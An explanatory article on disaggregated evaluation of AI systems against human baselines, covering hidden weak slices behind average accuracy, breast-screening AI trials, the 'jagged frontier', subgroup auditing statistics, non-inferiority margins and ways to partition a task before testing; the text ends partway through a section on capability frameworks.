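# Checking that an AI system beats humans in every part of a task, not only on average

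## Why an average can hide tasks where the model is worse

Comparisons between AI systems and people usually score each side by the share of cases it gets right. Hospitals, regulators and companies use these comparisons when deciding whether a system can take over work that people now do. But each score is an average over many kinds of case, so a system can score higher overall while doing worse than people on some kinds. Disaggregated evaluation compares the two on each kind of case separately, to find where the system is worse before anyone relies on it there.

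In a hypothetical test of 1,000 cases, 950 are common and 50 are rare. The model gets 97% of the common cases right, and people get 90%. On the rare cases, the model gets 60% right and people get 88%. Overall, the model scores about 95.2% and people score 89.9%, so the model is more than five points better on average even though it is 28 points worse on the rare cases. Its poor results on the rare cases barely affect the total because it makes only 14 more mistakes than people there and about 66 fewer on the common cases. Even if the model got every rare case wrong, it would still score higher overall, at about 92%.

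Using the model for every case is a good choice if all mistakes are equally serious. It may not be if the rare cases are the aggressive cancers, or if the system moves to a hospital where they are more common. The model's lead disappears when they make up one case in five. If staff can recognise the rare cases beforehand, they can do better than either people or the model alone by handling those cases themselves and giving the model the rest, which would get about 96.6% of all cases right.

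### Terms

The *domain* is the whole task that the system is meant to take over, such as reading screening mammograms (breast X-rays) or driving in a city. A *slice* is any subset of the domain's cases that share a describable property, such as mammograms of dense breasts or left turns at night. The property must be describable because any imperfect model does worse than people on the set of cases that it got wrong and they got right, and nobody can use that set unless its cases have something else in common. A *subdomain* is a slice that someone has named in advance as a meaningful part of the task. For example, a screening service might name women with a previous cancer. A *partition* divides the domain into slices that don't overlap and together cover every case, as age bands do for patients. "Dense breasts" and "over 60" are both slices but don't make a partition, since some women belong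 to both and some to neither.

The *human baseline* is the measured performance of the people, or the existing service, that the system would replace; in the example above it is 89.9% overall and 88% on the rare cases. *Superiority* is a statistical finding that the system beats this baseline by more than chance is likely to explain, for instance by catching more cancers. *Non-inferiority* is a weaker finding that the system, if worse at all, is worse by less than a margin fixed in advance. MASAI was a randomised trial of AI-supported breast screening in 105,934 women. According to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), women in the AI group had fewer interval cancers (those that surface between two screening rounds), 1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76, but the trial's finding on this outcome was only non-inferiority.

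Medicine rarely relies on plain accuracy, because an average over sick and healthy people can hide missed cases. In the British screening data behind *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, human readers found roughly 8.7 cancers per 1,000 women. A program that cleared every woman would be right about 99% of the time but miss every cancer. Doctors therefore report both *sensitivity*, the share of true cases that are caught, and *specificity*, the share of healthy cases that are correctly cleared. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that sensitivity in MASAI was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, or about 15 false alarms per 1,000 healthy women.

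Most medical models produce a score. The *AUC* is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the disease above a random healthy one. At an AUC of 0.9, a mammogram with cancer scores higher than one without it nine times in ten; 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The *operating point* is the threshold above which a score counts as positive. If a clinic recalls every woman who scores above 0.3 instead of 0.5, it catches more cancers but also recalls more healthy women. The same model, with the same AUC, can therefore have higher sensitivity than radiologists at one threshold and lower sensitivity at another. The AUC is also an average, taken over pairs of cases, so it can hide a weak slice just as accuracy can.

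### Where the "jagged frontier" comes from

*Jaggedness* is the unevenness of an AI system's abilities across tasks that people find similarly hard. The phrase "jagged frontier" spread from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), which came out as a working paper in September 2023 and in the journal *Organization Science* in March 2026. The paper reports an experiment with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Each consultant first did a task unaided, then was randomly assigned to continue without AI, with GPT-4 (the most capable model available at the time), or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

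About half of them, 385 people, worked through 18 tasks on inventing and launching a new shoe. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that graders rated their work about 32% higher. The other 373 got a brand-strategy case with one correct answer, which the designers chose because they judged it to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. To solve it, consultants had to reconcile a spreadsheet with clues hidden in interview notes. Without AI, 84.5% got it right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the introduction to prompting. On average, the two GPT-4 groups scored about 19 percentage points lower than the control group. GPT-4 handled the numbers but missed the clue, and many consultants followed it. Their write-ups were more coherent than the control group's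 even when the answer was wrong, so a manager skimming them would have had little reason to suspect a mistake.

This experiment measured people using AI, not AI alone. The 19-point fall in the consultants' accuracy reflects both how often GPT-4 was wrong and how often consultants followed it when they could have ignored it. A firm that wanted to hand the whole case to a model would need the model's own score, which can't be worked out from the 19 points. The experiment also included only one task outside the frontier, picked for that purpose, so it shows that such tasks exist in ordinary consulting work but doesn't establish how common they are. (The preregistration, the plan that the researchers filed beforehand, didn't contain the idea of a jagged frontier.) GPT-4 is now several generations old, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues write that the frontier is not fixed and that a new model can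 bring any given task inside it.

AI systems have remained uneven since GPT-4. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) called the leading systems jagged because they were good at expert-level questions in mathematics and science but unreliable at counting the objects in a picture or recovering from a basic error in a long piece of work.

For a clean comparison of model and people on the same cases, physical reasoning is a better place to look than consulting. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, used 1,200 short simulated videos that stop early; the viewer has to predict whether two objects will touch. About 100 people had judged each video. The best of three fairly small video models, V-JEPA2, came within a point of them overall. By type of scene, the results were these:

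| Scene | Model, % right | People, % right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking | 75.6 | 63.8 | +11.8 |
| Containment | 80.8 | 76.0 | +4.8 |
| Towers | 80.3 | 75.5 | +4.8 |
| Collision | 83.8 | 80.3 | +3.5 |
| Drop | 69.7 | 74.0 | −4.3 |
| Cloth | 60.9 | 67.7 | −6.8 |
| Dominoes | 58.2 | 68.7 | −10.5 |
| Rolling and sliding | 75.9 | 87.7 | −11.8 |
| All scenes | 73.2 | 74.2 | −1.0 |

Each type has only 150 videos, so the smaller gaps could easily be due to chance, but the large ones are harder to explain that way. The model trails people most on rolling and sliding, which people find easiest, and leads them most on linking, which they find hardest. Some of this pattern is arithmetic, since the model has less room to lead where people score high and more where they score low. But the model also made different mistakes from people. The model's and the people's majority answers differed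 on 26.4% of the videos, compared with 4.8% for two random halves of the human group.

### Why human strengths are a poor guide

A driving test takes less than an hour, and a bar exam samples a tiny part of the law. Both work tolerably well because people who have one skill tend to have related ones, so examiners can infer untested skills from tested ones. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell argues that this inference fails for AI systems, and that exams written for people make hidden assumptions, such as that the candidate hasn't memorised large parts of the internet. An AI system's high score therefore predicts much less about how it will do on cases the exam left out.

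The difficulty of a task for humans is some guide to its difficulty for models. In *CogToM* (2026), a set of tests of reasoning about what others think and perceive, the average accuracy of language models mostly tracked how often two human experts agreed on the answers. But on one cluster of tasks, the experts agreed more than 90% of the time and the models averaged between 30% and 80%. On some tasks about perception, the experts agreed completely and the models fell below 30%. Human difficulty doesn't predict these exceptions, which are what an evaluator needs to find.

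People also find it hard to stop assuming that an AI's abilities are correlated. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reported that participants expected this of an AI agent even after seeing evidence against it. In the laboratory experiment in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted GPT-4o's choices in a series of decision problems, and their average predictions were closer to human choices than to GPT-4o's.

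A hidden weakness can make a better model do worse in practice. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) gives an example with two models. One can do only arithmetic. The other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. The second model is at least as good on every question. But users who see it succeed at multivariable calculus will probably trust it with single-variable calculus too, while users of the first model stick to arithmetic. As a result, the stronger model does worse on the questions people give it.

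To study how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 responses in which someone estimated a model's chance of answering a question, saw how it had answered a different one, and revised the estimate. They used these patterns to work out which questions people would give to which model. Larger models did better than smaller ones when mistakes did little harm, but worse when mistakes did serious harm, because a short interaction with a large model had made people overconfident in it. The models are old now and the deployments were simulated, so the reversal may not hold for current systems. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the models' age, because users are hurt by uneven reliability that they can't see. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) builds this point into an economic model.

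### Better than which humans?

A model can be jagged, meaning that its performance is uneven across tasks, without being below the human average on any of them. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's distance from the human average on each task in standard deviations (the usual unit for how widely people's scores vary) and uses the spread of those distances as an index of jaggedness. In its worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 deviations above the human average on a mathematics contest and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles, giving an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was above the human average on both, by 2.29 and 0.47, but was still jagged, with an index of 0.91. A model equally far below the human average on every task would have an index of zero. Someone deciding whether to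 replace people with a model therefore needs to know whether it is above or below the human average on each task, which the index doesn't show.

The choice of humans can even change whether the model comes out ahead. If human scores follow a bell curve, a model 0.47 standard deviations above the average still scores below about a third of the people. Morris and colleagues also point out that the reference group may be ordinary adults or experts, and that people who can use calculators and search engines will perform differently from people working unaided. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of AI on chemistry and biology, asks developers to state at least how many people took part and what qualifications they had, because a comparison with "experts" is otherwise hard to interpret.

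Some evaluators compare the AI with the best human. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose research experiments, recruited 24 people with relevant research experience, had at least two of them attempt each task, and used the best attempt as the human baseline. This is stricter than using the average, though the best of two attempts is a lower baseline than the best of ten would be.

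In much professional work, an AI system would replace a service provided by several people rather than one individual. Suppose that the radiologists at a clinic catch 75% of cancers on average, that the best of them catches 85%, and that the clinic catches 82% by having two radiologists read every mammogram. A model that catches 80% does better than the average radiologist, but worse than both the best one and the clinic. For a decision about replacement, the clinic's rate seems the right comparison, since patients would be giving up the clinic's current service.

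Breast screening has evaluations of this kind because double reading is established practice there. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* re-examined the records of 50,000 women from two British centres, with AI replacing the second reader. Where the two readings called for arbitration, human readers settled the case, as they normally would. After arbitration, the combination of AI and a human reader was non-inferior to two human readers on both sensitivity and specificity, with a margin of 5%. This supports replacing one of the two readers with AI, but not removing the human checks. In arbitration, human readers overruled some of the AI's false alarms and also some of its correct ones.

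The other British study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation*, made the same substitution and estimated that detection would rise from 8.7 to 10.2 cancers per 1,000 women at centres that arbitrate every recall. It also counted 40 cancers, 35 of them high-risk, that two human readers had found and that a human plus the AI missed. Swapping one radiologist for another would also lose some cancers and gain others, so the 40 may reflect only ordinary variation between readers. Or they may involve a kind of tumour or breast on which the AI is reliably weaker. The overall detection rate can't show which explanation is right, and a screening service would need to make a different decision if the AI had such a weakness.

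The human baseline can also differ between slices. Many services send their difficult cases to specialists, so the people who handle a rare slice may be better than the average practitioner whose score is used as "human performance" elsewhere. Anyone claiming that a system can take over a domain therefore has to specify who the humans are in each part of it, and what evidence, beyond an overall score, would show that the system is at least as good as those people in each part that matters.

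## Theory: what it takes to show superiority in every slice

An overall score puts some limit on how badly a system can do inside a slice, but usually a loose one. Suppose an evaluator partitions a domain into K slices. Slice k holds a share wₖ of the cases, and the shares add up to 1. The model gets a fraction mₖ of that slice right and people get hₖ, so the model's advantage there is aₖ = mₖ − hₖ. Each side's overall accuracy is its accuracy in each slice multiplied by the slice's share, all added up. Subtracting the human total from the model's gives

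overall advantage = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_K a_K.

In the earlier example of 950 common and 50 rare cases, this is 0.95 × 7 − 0.05 × 28, or 5.25 points. The identity holds only when the slices form a partition, because overlapping slices would count some cases twice. It also holds for sensitivity if each slice is weighted by its share of the cancers, not its share of all the women screened. It fails for the AUC, which compares pairs of patients, because the two patients in a pair can come from different slices.

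Suppose the evaluator knows only the model's overall error rate, e. The errors inside a slice with share w can't outnumber all the errors, so w times the slice's error rate is at most e. This means the slice's error rate can be as high as e/w, capped at 1. The model in the example is wrong on 4.85% of all cases, so its error rate on a slice with a 5% share could be as high as 97%. If a slice's share is smaller than e, the model could be wrong on every case in it.

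The same bound shows how low the model's overall error rate must be to guarantee that it does no worse than people on the rare cases. People are wrong on 12% of these cases, which make up 5% of all cases, so the model's overall error rate would have to be 0.6% or less (12% of 5%). For a slice with a 1% share and the same human error rate, it would have to be 0.12% or less. Real errors are rarely as concentrated in one slice as the bound allows, but the overall score doesn't show where they are.

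### When the mix of cases changes

A system rarely meets the same mix of cases in use as it did in testing. If slice k has share vₖ in deployment and the model's advantage over people within each slice, aₖ, stays the same, the overall advantage becomes v₁a₁ + … + v_K a_K. The model does at least as well as people under every possible mix of slices only if every aₖ is zero or more, because a mix with enough cases from a slice where aₖ is negative would make it worse overall. Doing at least as well in every slice is therefore useful in practice, since a hospital, for example, can't be sure which patients it will see in five years.

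Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, models an organisation that chooses a system by its score on a public benchmark whose mix of tasks differs from the organisation's own. In this model, deployment loss exceeds benchmark loss exactly when the tasks the organisation uses the system for most are those it handles worst. If the benchmark gives n tasks equal weight, deployment loss minus benchmark loss equals n times the covariance between how much the organisation uses the system for each task and how often the system fails at it.

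For instance, a system might fail on 2%, 5% and 20% of the cases in three tasks, which gives a loss of 9% on a benchmark that weights the tasks equally. A firm that does 70% of its work in the hardest task, 20% in the middle one and 10% in the easiest would see a loss of 15.2%. A firm with the opposite mix would see 4.4%, and neither firm could work out its own loss from the benchmark's average.

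*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans's earlier version, gives a reason to expect the bad case. It places tasks along a line, where the system has the right answers at scattered points and interpolates between them, so its errors are larger where the gaps are wider. The paper compares this to a bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the walk on the long span, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. In general, the average gap that users meet is the plain average multiplied by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. If the known points are scattered at random, CV is 1, and users experience twice the error that a benchmark with one question per gap would measure. Doubling the number of known points halves every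 gap but leaves this factor of two unchanged, so in the model a larger system is better everywhere but equally uneven in relative terms.

The factor of two depends on the benchmark testing each gap once and on people's tasks being spread evenly along the line. Developers have good reason to train hardest on the tasks people use most, which would have the opposite effect. The exposure result in the newer version seems safer to rely on, because the covariance can be positive or negative and an organisation can estimate it from its own records.

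The remedy for both versions is for the provider to report performance by category of task, so that each buyer can weight the figures by its own share of tasks in each category. But this only corrects for a change in the shares. It doesn't help if the cases within a category are different in the new setting, or if the benchmark never measured what matters there.

Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, call a benchmark complete for a decision if any two systems with the same benchmark results would warrant the same decision. Overall accuracy is incomplete in this sense whenever a weak slice matters, since two models can both score 95% while only one is safe on the rare cases. In one controlled experiment they ran, prediction intervals contained the true value 94.98% of the time for the quantity the benchmark measured, but 10.07% of the time for an unmeasured quantity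 that mattered in deployment.

### Slices chosen after the fact

Almost no system can be better than people in literally every slice, because the cases that the model got wrong and people got right would count as a slice. Even if a model is right 99% of the time, people are right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the model will be wrong and people right in about 90 of 10,000 cases. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, similarly point out that anyone could accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to the group of people it misclassified. They compare the accusation to overfitting, in which a rule matches the quirks of one dataset and fails on the next.

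Requiring slices to have a describable property rules out the crudest version of this trick, but an evaluator can still combine attributes into a huge number of descriptions. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a patient allow more than a billion combinations, so an evaluator who has seen the errors can nearly always find a description that fits a few of them, such as "women aged 61 to 63 with an implant who were scanned on a Tuesday". An evaluator who makes a claim about every slice therefore has to specify which family of slices it covers, without looking at the outcomes used to test it.

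A family that is too small can hide failures in groups it leaves out. Kearns and colleagues describe a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. In a population split evenly by race and by gender, it accepts half of each race and half of each gender. Checking race and gender separately would not reveal that it rejects every black woman. They call this fairness gerrymandering. The same thing can happen when comparing a model with doctors. Suppose that a model is 10 points better than radiologists for older women with dense breasts and for younger women without them, and 8 points worse for the two remaining groups. If the four groups are the same size, the model is one point better in each age group and each density group.

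*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* includes experiments in which standard machine-learning methods produced such violations on real data. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2026 review, later experiments found them to be widespread. In those experiments, common methods for making a classifier fair often met their targets for each attribute separately but left large gaps for combinations of attributes.

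### What an audit of many slices can guarantee

The number of slices grows quickly when an evaluator checks combinations of attributes. With d yes-or-no attributes, Kearns and colleagues count 2ᵈ groups, so 20 attributes define about a million. Collecting enough data is not the main obstacle, because the number of cases needed to estimate all the groups to a given precision grows roughly in proportion to d, not 2ᵈ. Going from 10 attributes to 20 multiplies the number of groups by about a thousand but only about doubles the data needed. A similar result holds for infinite families of groups with a finite *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases that the family can divide up in every possible way.

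Kearns and colleagues count a violation when a group's share of the population, multiplied by the gap between that group and the whole population, exceeds a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, a group that makes up 20% of the population can differ by at most 5 percentage points, but one that makes up 2% can differ by 50. This limit has the same form as the e/w bound and protects small slices just as poorly.

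The harder problem is computation. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a group that a classifier treats differently is equivalent to *weak agnostic learning*, which means finding a rule that predicts labels slightly better than chance, even if no rule fits them well. If a classifier treats a group differently, knowing who belongs to the group helps to predict the classifier's decisions. Conversely, a simple rule that predicts those decisions better than chance picks out a group that the classifier treats differently. Computer scientists have strong reasons to think that no fast algorithm solves this learning problem in every case, even when the rules are only conjunctions such as "female and over 60 and diabetic". If so, no fast audit can be sure of finding every group that the classifier treats differently.

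This is a worst-case result, and ordinary learning methods often do well on problems that are intractable in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression to search for unfairly treated groups in a dataset on communities and crime with 18 protected attributes, and they report that it worked well enough both to audit classifiers and to train fairer ones. For an evaluator, the hardness result matters mostly when a search finds no weak slice, because the search may have missed one. If a search does find a weak slice, anyone can check it.

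Statistical guarantees are available when a family of slices is small enough to check in full. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives methods for two jobs, called certifying and flagging. Both require only the model's outputs on cases that its developers held back from training.

To certify groups, Cherian and Candès compute a bound on the model's performance in each one, such that all the bounds are correct together with, say, 95% probability. They use the bootstrap, which means they draw many new test sets at random from the original one, allowing repeats, and record the largest change in any group's estimate each time. The size of these changes determines how cautious the bounds must be. They also rescale the estimates, because the large swings in tiny groups would otherwise make every bound useless. In one demonstration with 4,000 simulated cases,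 a model's prediction intervals were supposed to contain the true value 90% of the time. Across 1,275 overlapping ranges of the input, the audit showed with 95% confidence that the rate was at least 80.2% in every range of length 1 and at least 83.0% in every range of length 2.

Flagging picks out groups where the model does badly. A false alarm does less harm than a false certificate, so Cherian and Candès accept a weaker guarantee for flagging, a limit on the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of flags that are wrong. Their example is COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. Using records on 6,781 people, they searched combinations of race, sex and age for groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average, holding the false discovery rate at 10%. The method flagged nearly every group of defendants under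 25. Earlier work had concentrated on race, but they traced much of the disparity among black defendants to the younger ones.

These methods compare a group with a target, but they are easy to adapt to compare a model with people. An evaluator can score each case +1 if only the model got it wrong, −1 if only the person did, and 0 otherwise, then audit the average score in each slice against zero. The theorem behind the certificates covers any bounded score, including this one. The proof for flags covers only slices that don't overlap or scores with two values, so it doesn't cover this three-valued score when slices overlap, although Cherian and Candès expect the method to work beyond the cases they prove.

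The certificates' guarantees are exact only in the limit of large samples. In a simulation with 200 cases, bounds that should have held simultaneously 90% of the time did so 81% of the time. With small samples, the method also fails to certify many groups that qualify. In another simulation, it certified 15% of qualifying groups with 100 test cases and 71% with 1,600. Where performance was close to the required standard throughout, it certified only 6% even with 1,600 cases.

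### Two claims that need opposite tests

Claiming that a model is worse than humans in no slice requires a different statistical test from claiming that it is worse in a particular slice. To claim that no slice is worse, an evaluator has to start by assuming that at least one is, then show that every slice passes its own test. Statisticians call this an *intersection-union test*. *Familial inference* (2022) credits it to Berger, who proved in 1982 that if each separate test has at most a 5% chance of a false pass, so does the whole procedure. The evaluator therefore doesn't need to correct for the number of slices. If the model is worse in some slice, the evaluator can wrongly claim otherwise only if that slice passes by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other slices to pass too can only lower that chance. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) notes that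 if the model is worse in two independent slices, the chance that both pass is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%.

Requiring a system to pass a test in every slice makes a good system more likely to fail. A test's *power* is its chance of passing a system that deserves to pass. If a system deserves to pass in ten independent slices and each test has 90% power, its chance of passing all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The whole procedure can never have more power than its weakest test, as *Power and sample size for clinical trials* points out, so one small slice can be enough to make a good system fail. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) therefore recommends adjusting the power of each test and leaving the significance level alone. For a 90% chance of passing all ten slices, each test needs about 99% power, which takes roughly 80% more cases per slice than 90% power does.

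An evaluator who instead searches many slices for one where the model is worse runs a higher risk of false alarms. At a 5% level, each slice where the model is no worse has a 5% chance of looking significantly worse. Across 20 independent slices of this kind, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests. Each of the 20 slices is then tested at the 0.25% level, and the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%, whether or not the slices overlap. But the stricter level makes real weaknesses harder to detect. When missing a weakness would be dangerous, it is often better to keep the 5% level and treat any apparent weakness as a suspicion to test on new cases.

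Drug regulators make the same distinction. A trial may measure several outcomes, such as survival and pain. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (draft 2017, final guidance 2022) warns that the risk of a false conclusion grows when success on any one outcome would be enough. It treats trials that must succeed on every outcome as a separate case that needs no adjustment for this risk.

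Evaluators can go badly wrong by using a test that searches for deficits to support a claim that there are none. They search 20 slices, apply a correction for multiple comparisons, find no significant deficit, and conclude that the model is at least as good as people in every slice. But a smaller test set or a stricter correction makes a significant deficit harder to find, so weaker evidence makes this conclusion easier to reach. In a slice of 40 cases, a model with eight errors against four for people is 10 points behind, but chance could easily produce that difference.

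The exemption from correction also applies only to the claim about all the slices together. Suppose a hospital tests 20 slices and plans to use the model only in those that pass. Each inadequate slice has a 5% chance of passing, so if all 20 were inadequate, one would pass on average. Claiming that every slice that passed is adequate requires a simultaneous guarantee like Cherian and Candès's certificates. If the slices came from searching the data, Cherian and Candès suggest splitting the cases, finding the slices in one half and testing them in the other. An evaluator can also run the search on decoy groups with no real weakness to see how often it raises false alarms.

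### Margins and small slices

Even a very good model will usually fail a test of superiority in every slice. In a slice where the model and people are equally accurate, the model passes a test at the 5% level only 5% of the time, however many cases there are. A workable standard for every slice is therefore non-inferiority. The evaluator sets a margin, calculates a confidence interval for the model's accuracy minus people's, and judges the model non-inferior if it is worse by less than the margin even at the lower end of the interval. With a margin of 5 points, an interval from −4 to +2 passes because −4 is above −5.

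Choosing a margin means judging how much harm is tolerable, and one margin rarely suits every slice. If people miss 20% of cancers in one slice, a 5-point margin allows the model to miss up to 25%. In a slice where people miss 2%, the same margin allows up to 7%, more than three times the human rate. By the weighted-average identity, a model that is 4 points worse in every slice is also 4 points worse overall, yet with enough data it would pass a 5-point test in every slice. Trials with several outcomes sometimes address this by requiring non-inferiority on all of them and superiority on at least one. For an AI system, the natural equivalent is non-inferiority in each slice and superiority overall.

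Small slices often produce no errors, which can look more reassuring than it should. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the largest error rate that is still plausible after n cases with no errors. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this *rule of three* to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients with no complications. After 50 cases with no errors, the true error rate could still be about 6%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 cases with no errors.

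*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes, in the context of drug side effects, that the rule also works for subgroups. In that case, n is the number of cases in the subgroup. For sensitivity, n includes only the cancers, which can be scarce even in a large screening trial. A single error raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Even with no errors, an evaluator who wants the bound to hold in 20 slices at once needs to use about 6/n.

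*Partial pooling* gets more out of small slices by borrowing information from the others. Instead of taking each slice's result at face value, the evaluator moves it towards the average of all the slices. A simple version is

pooled estimate = (n × slice's own rate + k × average rate) / (n + k),

where n is the number of cases in the slice and k is larger when the slices tend to resemble each other. Suppose that k is 40 and the average accuracy is 95%. A slice of 10 cases with 6 right has a raw accuracy of 60% and a pooled estimate of 88%. A slice of 400 cases with the same raw accuracy has a pooled estimate of about 63%, since its own data outweigh the average. When slices really are similar, pooled estimates are more accurate on the whole, because an extreme result in ten cases is usually mostly luck.

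But if the model really does fail on 40% of the cases in that small slice, pooling makes a severe failure look mild. Pooling misleads most when a slice is both small and unlike the rest, and the hidden weaknesses an evaluator is looking for are often in such slices. It helps to pool only slices that have a plausible reason to behave alike, and to publish the raw counts next to the pooled figures.

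Statisticians disagree about how far to trust such estimates. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for using outside knowledge when an event has never occurred in the data, partly because supposedly neutral starting assumptions can conflict. With no errors in 50 cases, for example, two standard neutral assumptions give estimated error rates of 1.9% and 1.0%. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) accepts that Bayesian models, the usual tools for pooling, may estimate group performance more accurately than raw rates do, but objects that they don't support the same kind of statistical and ethical analysis as a confidence interval. When the decision is whether to replace people, the objection seems to carry more weight. A pooled estimate is a good guide to which slices to test next, but if a small slice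 passes only because of results in other slices, the evidence that the model works there rests on assuming that the slices are similar.

Another approach uses unlabelled cases, which are often plentiful. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) describes a method by Gao and Gronsbell that predicts the missing outcomes, calibrates the predictions, and combines them with the labelled cases. The method does not take accuracy figures directly from other slices, but it depends on good predictions within the slice.

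### Three verdicts on a slice

After testing a slice, an evaluator can reach one of three verdicts. The model is *shown adequate* if the whole confidence interval for its accuracy minus human accuracy lies above the negative of the margin. It is *shown worse* if it fails that test and the whole interval lies below zero. Otherwise the slice is *undetermined*. With a 5-point margin, an interval from −4 to −1 counts as adequate because the evaluator decided beforehand to tolerate a loss of up to 5 points, but the loss is real and belongs in the published results. The verdicts correspond roughly to Cherian and Candès's certified groups, flagged groups and groups that are neither. An evaluator who gives verdicts on many slices at once needs wider intervals.

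Two slices with the same result can get different verdicts if one has fewer cases. Suppose the model is one point behind people in both, and the margin is 5 points. In a slice of 400 cases, the interval might run from −4 to +2, which is within the margin, so the model is shown to be adequate. In a slice of 100 cases, the interval would be about twice as wide, from −7 to +5, so the slice is undetermined. The model could be well ahead of people or unacceptably far behind. The evaluator would need about four times as many cases to get an interval as narrow as the first.

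## Ways to divide a task before testing

The number of undetermined slices depends largely on how the evaluator divides the domain. Suppose a screening trial includes 100,000 women, about 870 of whom have cancer. Dividing them into four age bands would leave about 200 cancers in each band on average. Dividing them further by ten clinics, three makes of scanner and four grades of breast density would create 480 slices, with fewer than two cancers each on average.

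The slices in a useful partition have to be large and together cover every case. If an evaluator drops the scans that fit no category, the results no longer support replacing people in the whole domain. The evaluator also has to define the slices before seeing any results, for the reasons given in the previous section.

The slices should separate cases by how much harm an error would do. Suppose a slice contains 50 slow-growing cancers and 50 aggressive ones, and radiologists catch 40 of each. A model that catches 48 of the slow-growing cancers and 34 of the aggressive ones finds more cancers overall, 82 to 80, but it misses six more of the aggressive ones, where a miss does the most harm.

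Finally, staff should be able to tell which slice a case belongs to before they know the answer. Otherwise they can't use the slices for *routing*, which means sending some cases to the model and others to people by a rule set in advance. This requirement often conflicts with the one about harm. For example, a clinic can test a model on aggressive cancers, but it can't route those women to a radiologist, because nobody knows a cancer is aggressive until after a biopsy. The clinic would need a proxy it can see beforehand, such as age or family history.

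### Five kinds of partition

The easiest way to divide a task is by *recorded attributes*. A screening service already knows each woman's age, the clinic she attended and the scanner that took the image, so it can assign every case to a slice in advance (with "not recorded" as a slice of its own). But services record these attributes for administrative reasons, so the model's accuracy may not vary with any of them, and they are a poor guide to harm.

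In *failure mode and effects analysis*, a method from engineering, a team lists the ways a process can go wrong and scores each from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it happens and how hard it is to detect in time. Traditionally, the team then multiplies the three scores. In breast screening, a missed invasive cancer might score 9 × 2 × 9 = 162, and an unnecessary recall 4 × 7 × 2 = 56. The product can mislead, since a minor fault that scores 3 × 8 × 8 = 192 outranks the missed cancer. Sorting by severity first seems better for choosing slices. The team also has to turn each failure into a set of cases, which for missed cancers is the women who have an invasive cancer. The list contains only failures that somebody thought of.

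*Lists of occupational tasks* divide work the way employers do. The usual source is O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which breaks each job into tasks. An accountant's job, for example, includes preparing tax returns and examining a client's records. Managers can easily recognise these tasks, but mistakes within a single task can range from trivial to very serious.

*Human ability scales* divide cases by the level of each ability they require. Zhou and colleagues (2025), cited by Morris and colleagues, rated test questions from 0 to 5 on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science. A question might need level 4 reasoning but only level 1 knowledge. Plotting a model's success rate against the level shows where it starts to fail, which helps predict how it will do on new questions rated the same way. The ratings don't measure the consequences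 of a mistake.

An evaluator can also have software build a *skill tree* from the test questions. In EvalTree, which Zeng and colleagues published in 2025, a language model writes a short description of the skill that each question requires. The program groups similar descriptions, splits each group into smaller ones, and has the language model label every branch. A mathematics test might yield a branch for geometry, with a smaller branch for volumes of solids. A statistical test then identifies the branches where a model does badly. The tree doesn't depend on any model's answers, so an evaluator can fix it in advance. The evaluator can use a broader branch where the narrower ones have too few questions. But the tree leaves out any part of the job that the test has no questions about, even an important one.

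Specialists can also divide a disease into subtypes, algorithms can learn groups from a model's errors, and road-safety researchers sort records by type of crash.

### Capability frameworks and jaggedness profiles

For general-purpose models, which have no single domain, the choice of categories is wider still. Morris and colleagues propose three frameworks and set out what they see as the advantages and drawbacks of each:

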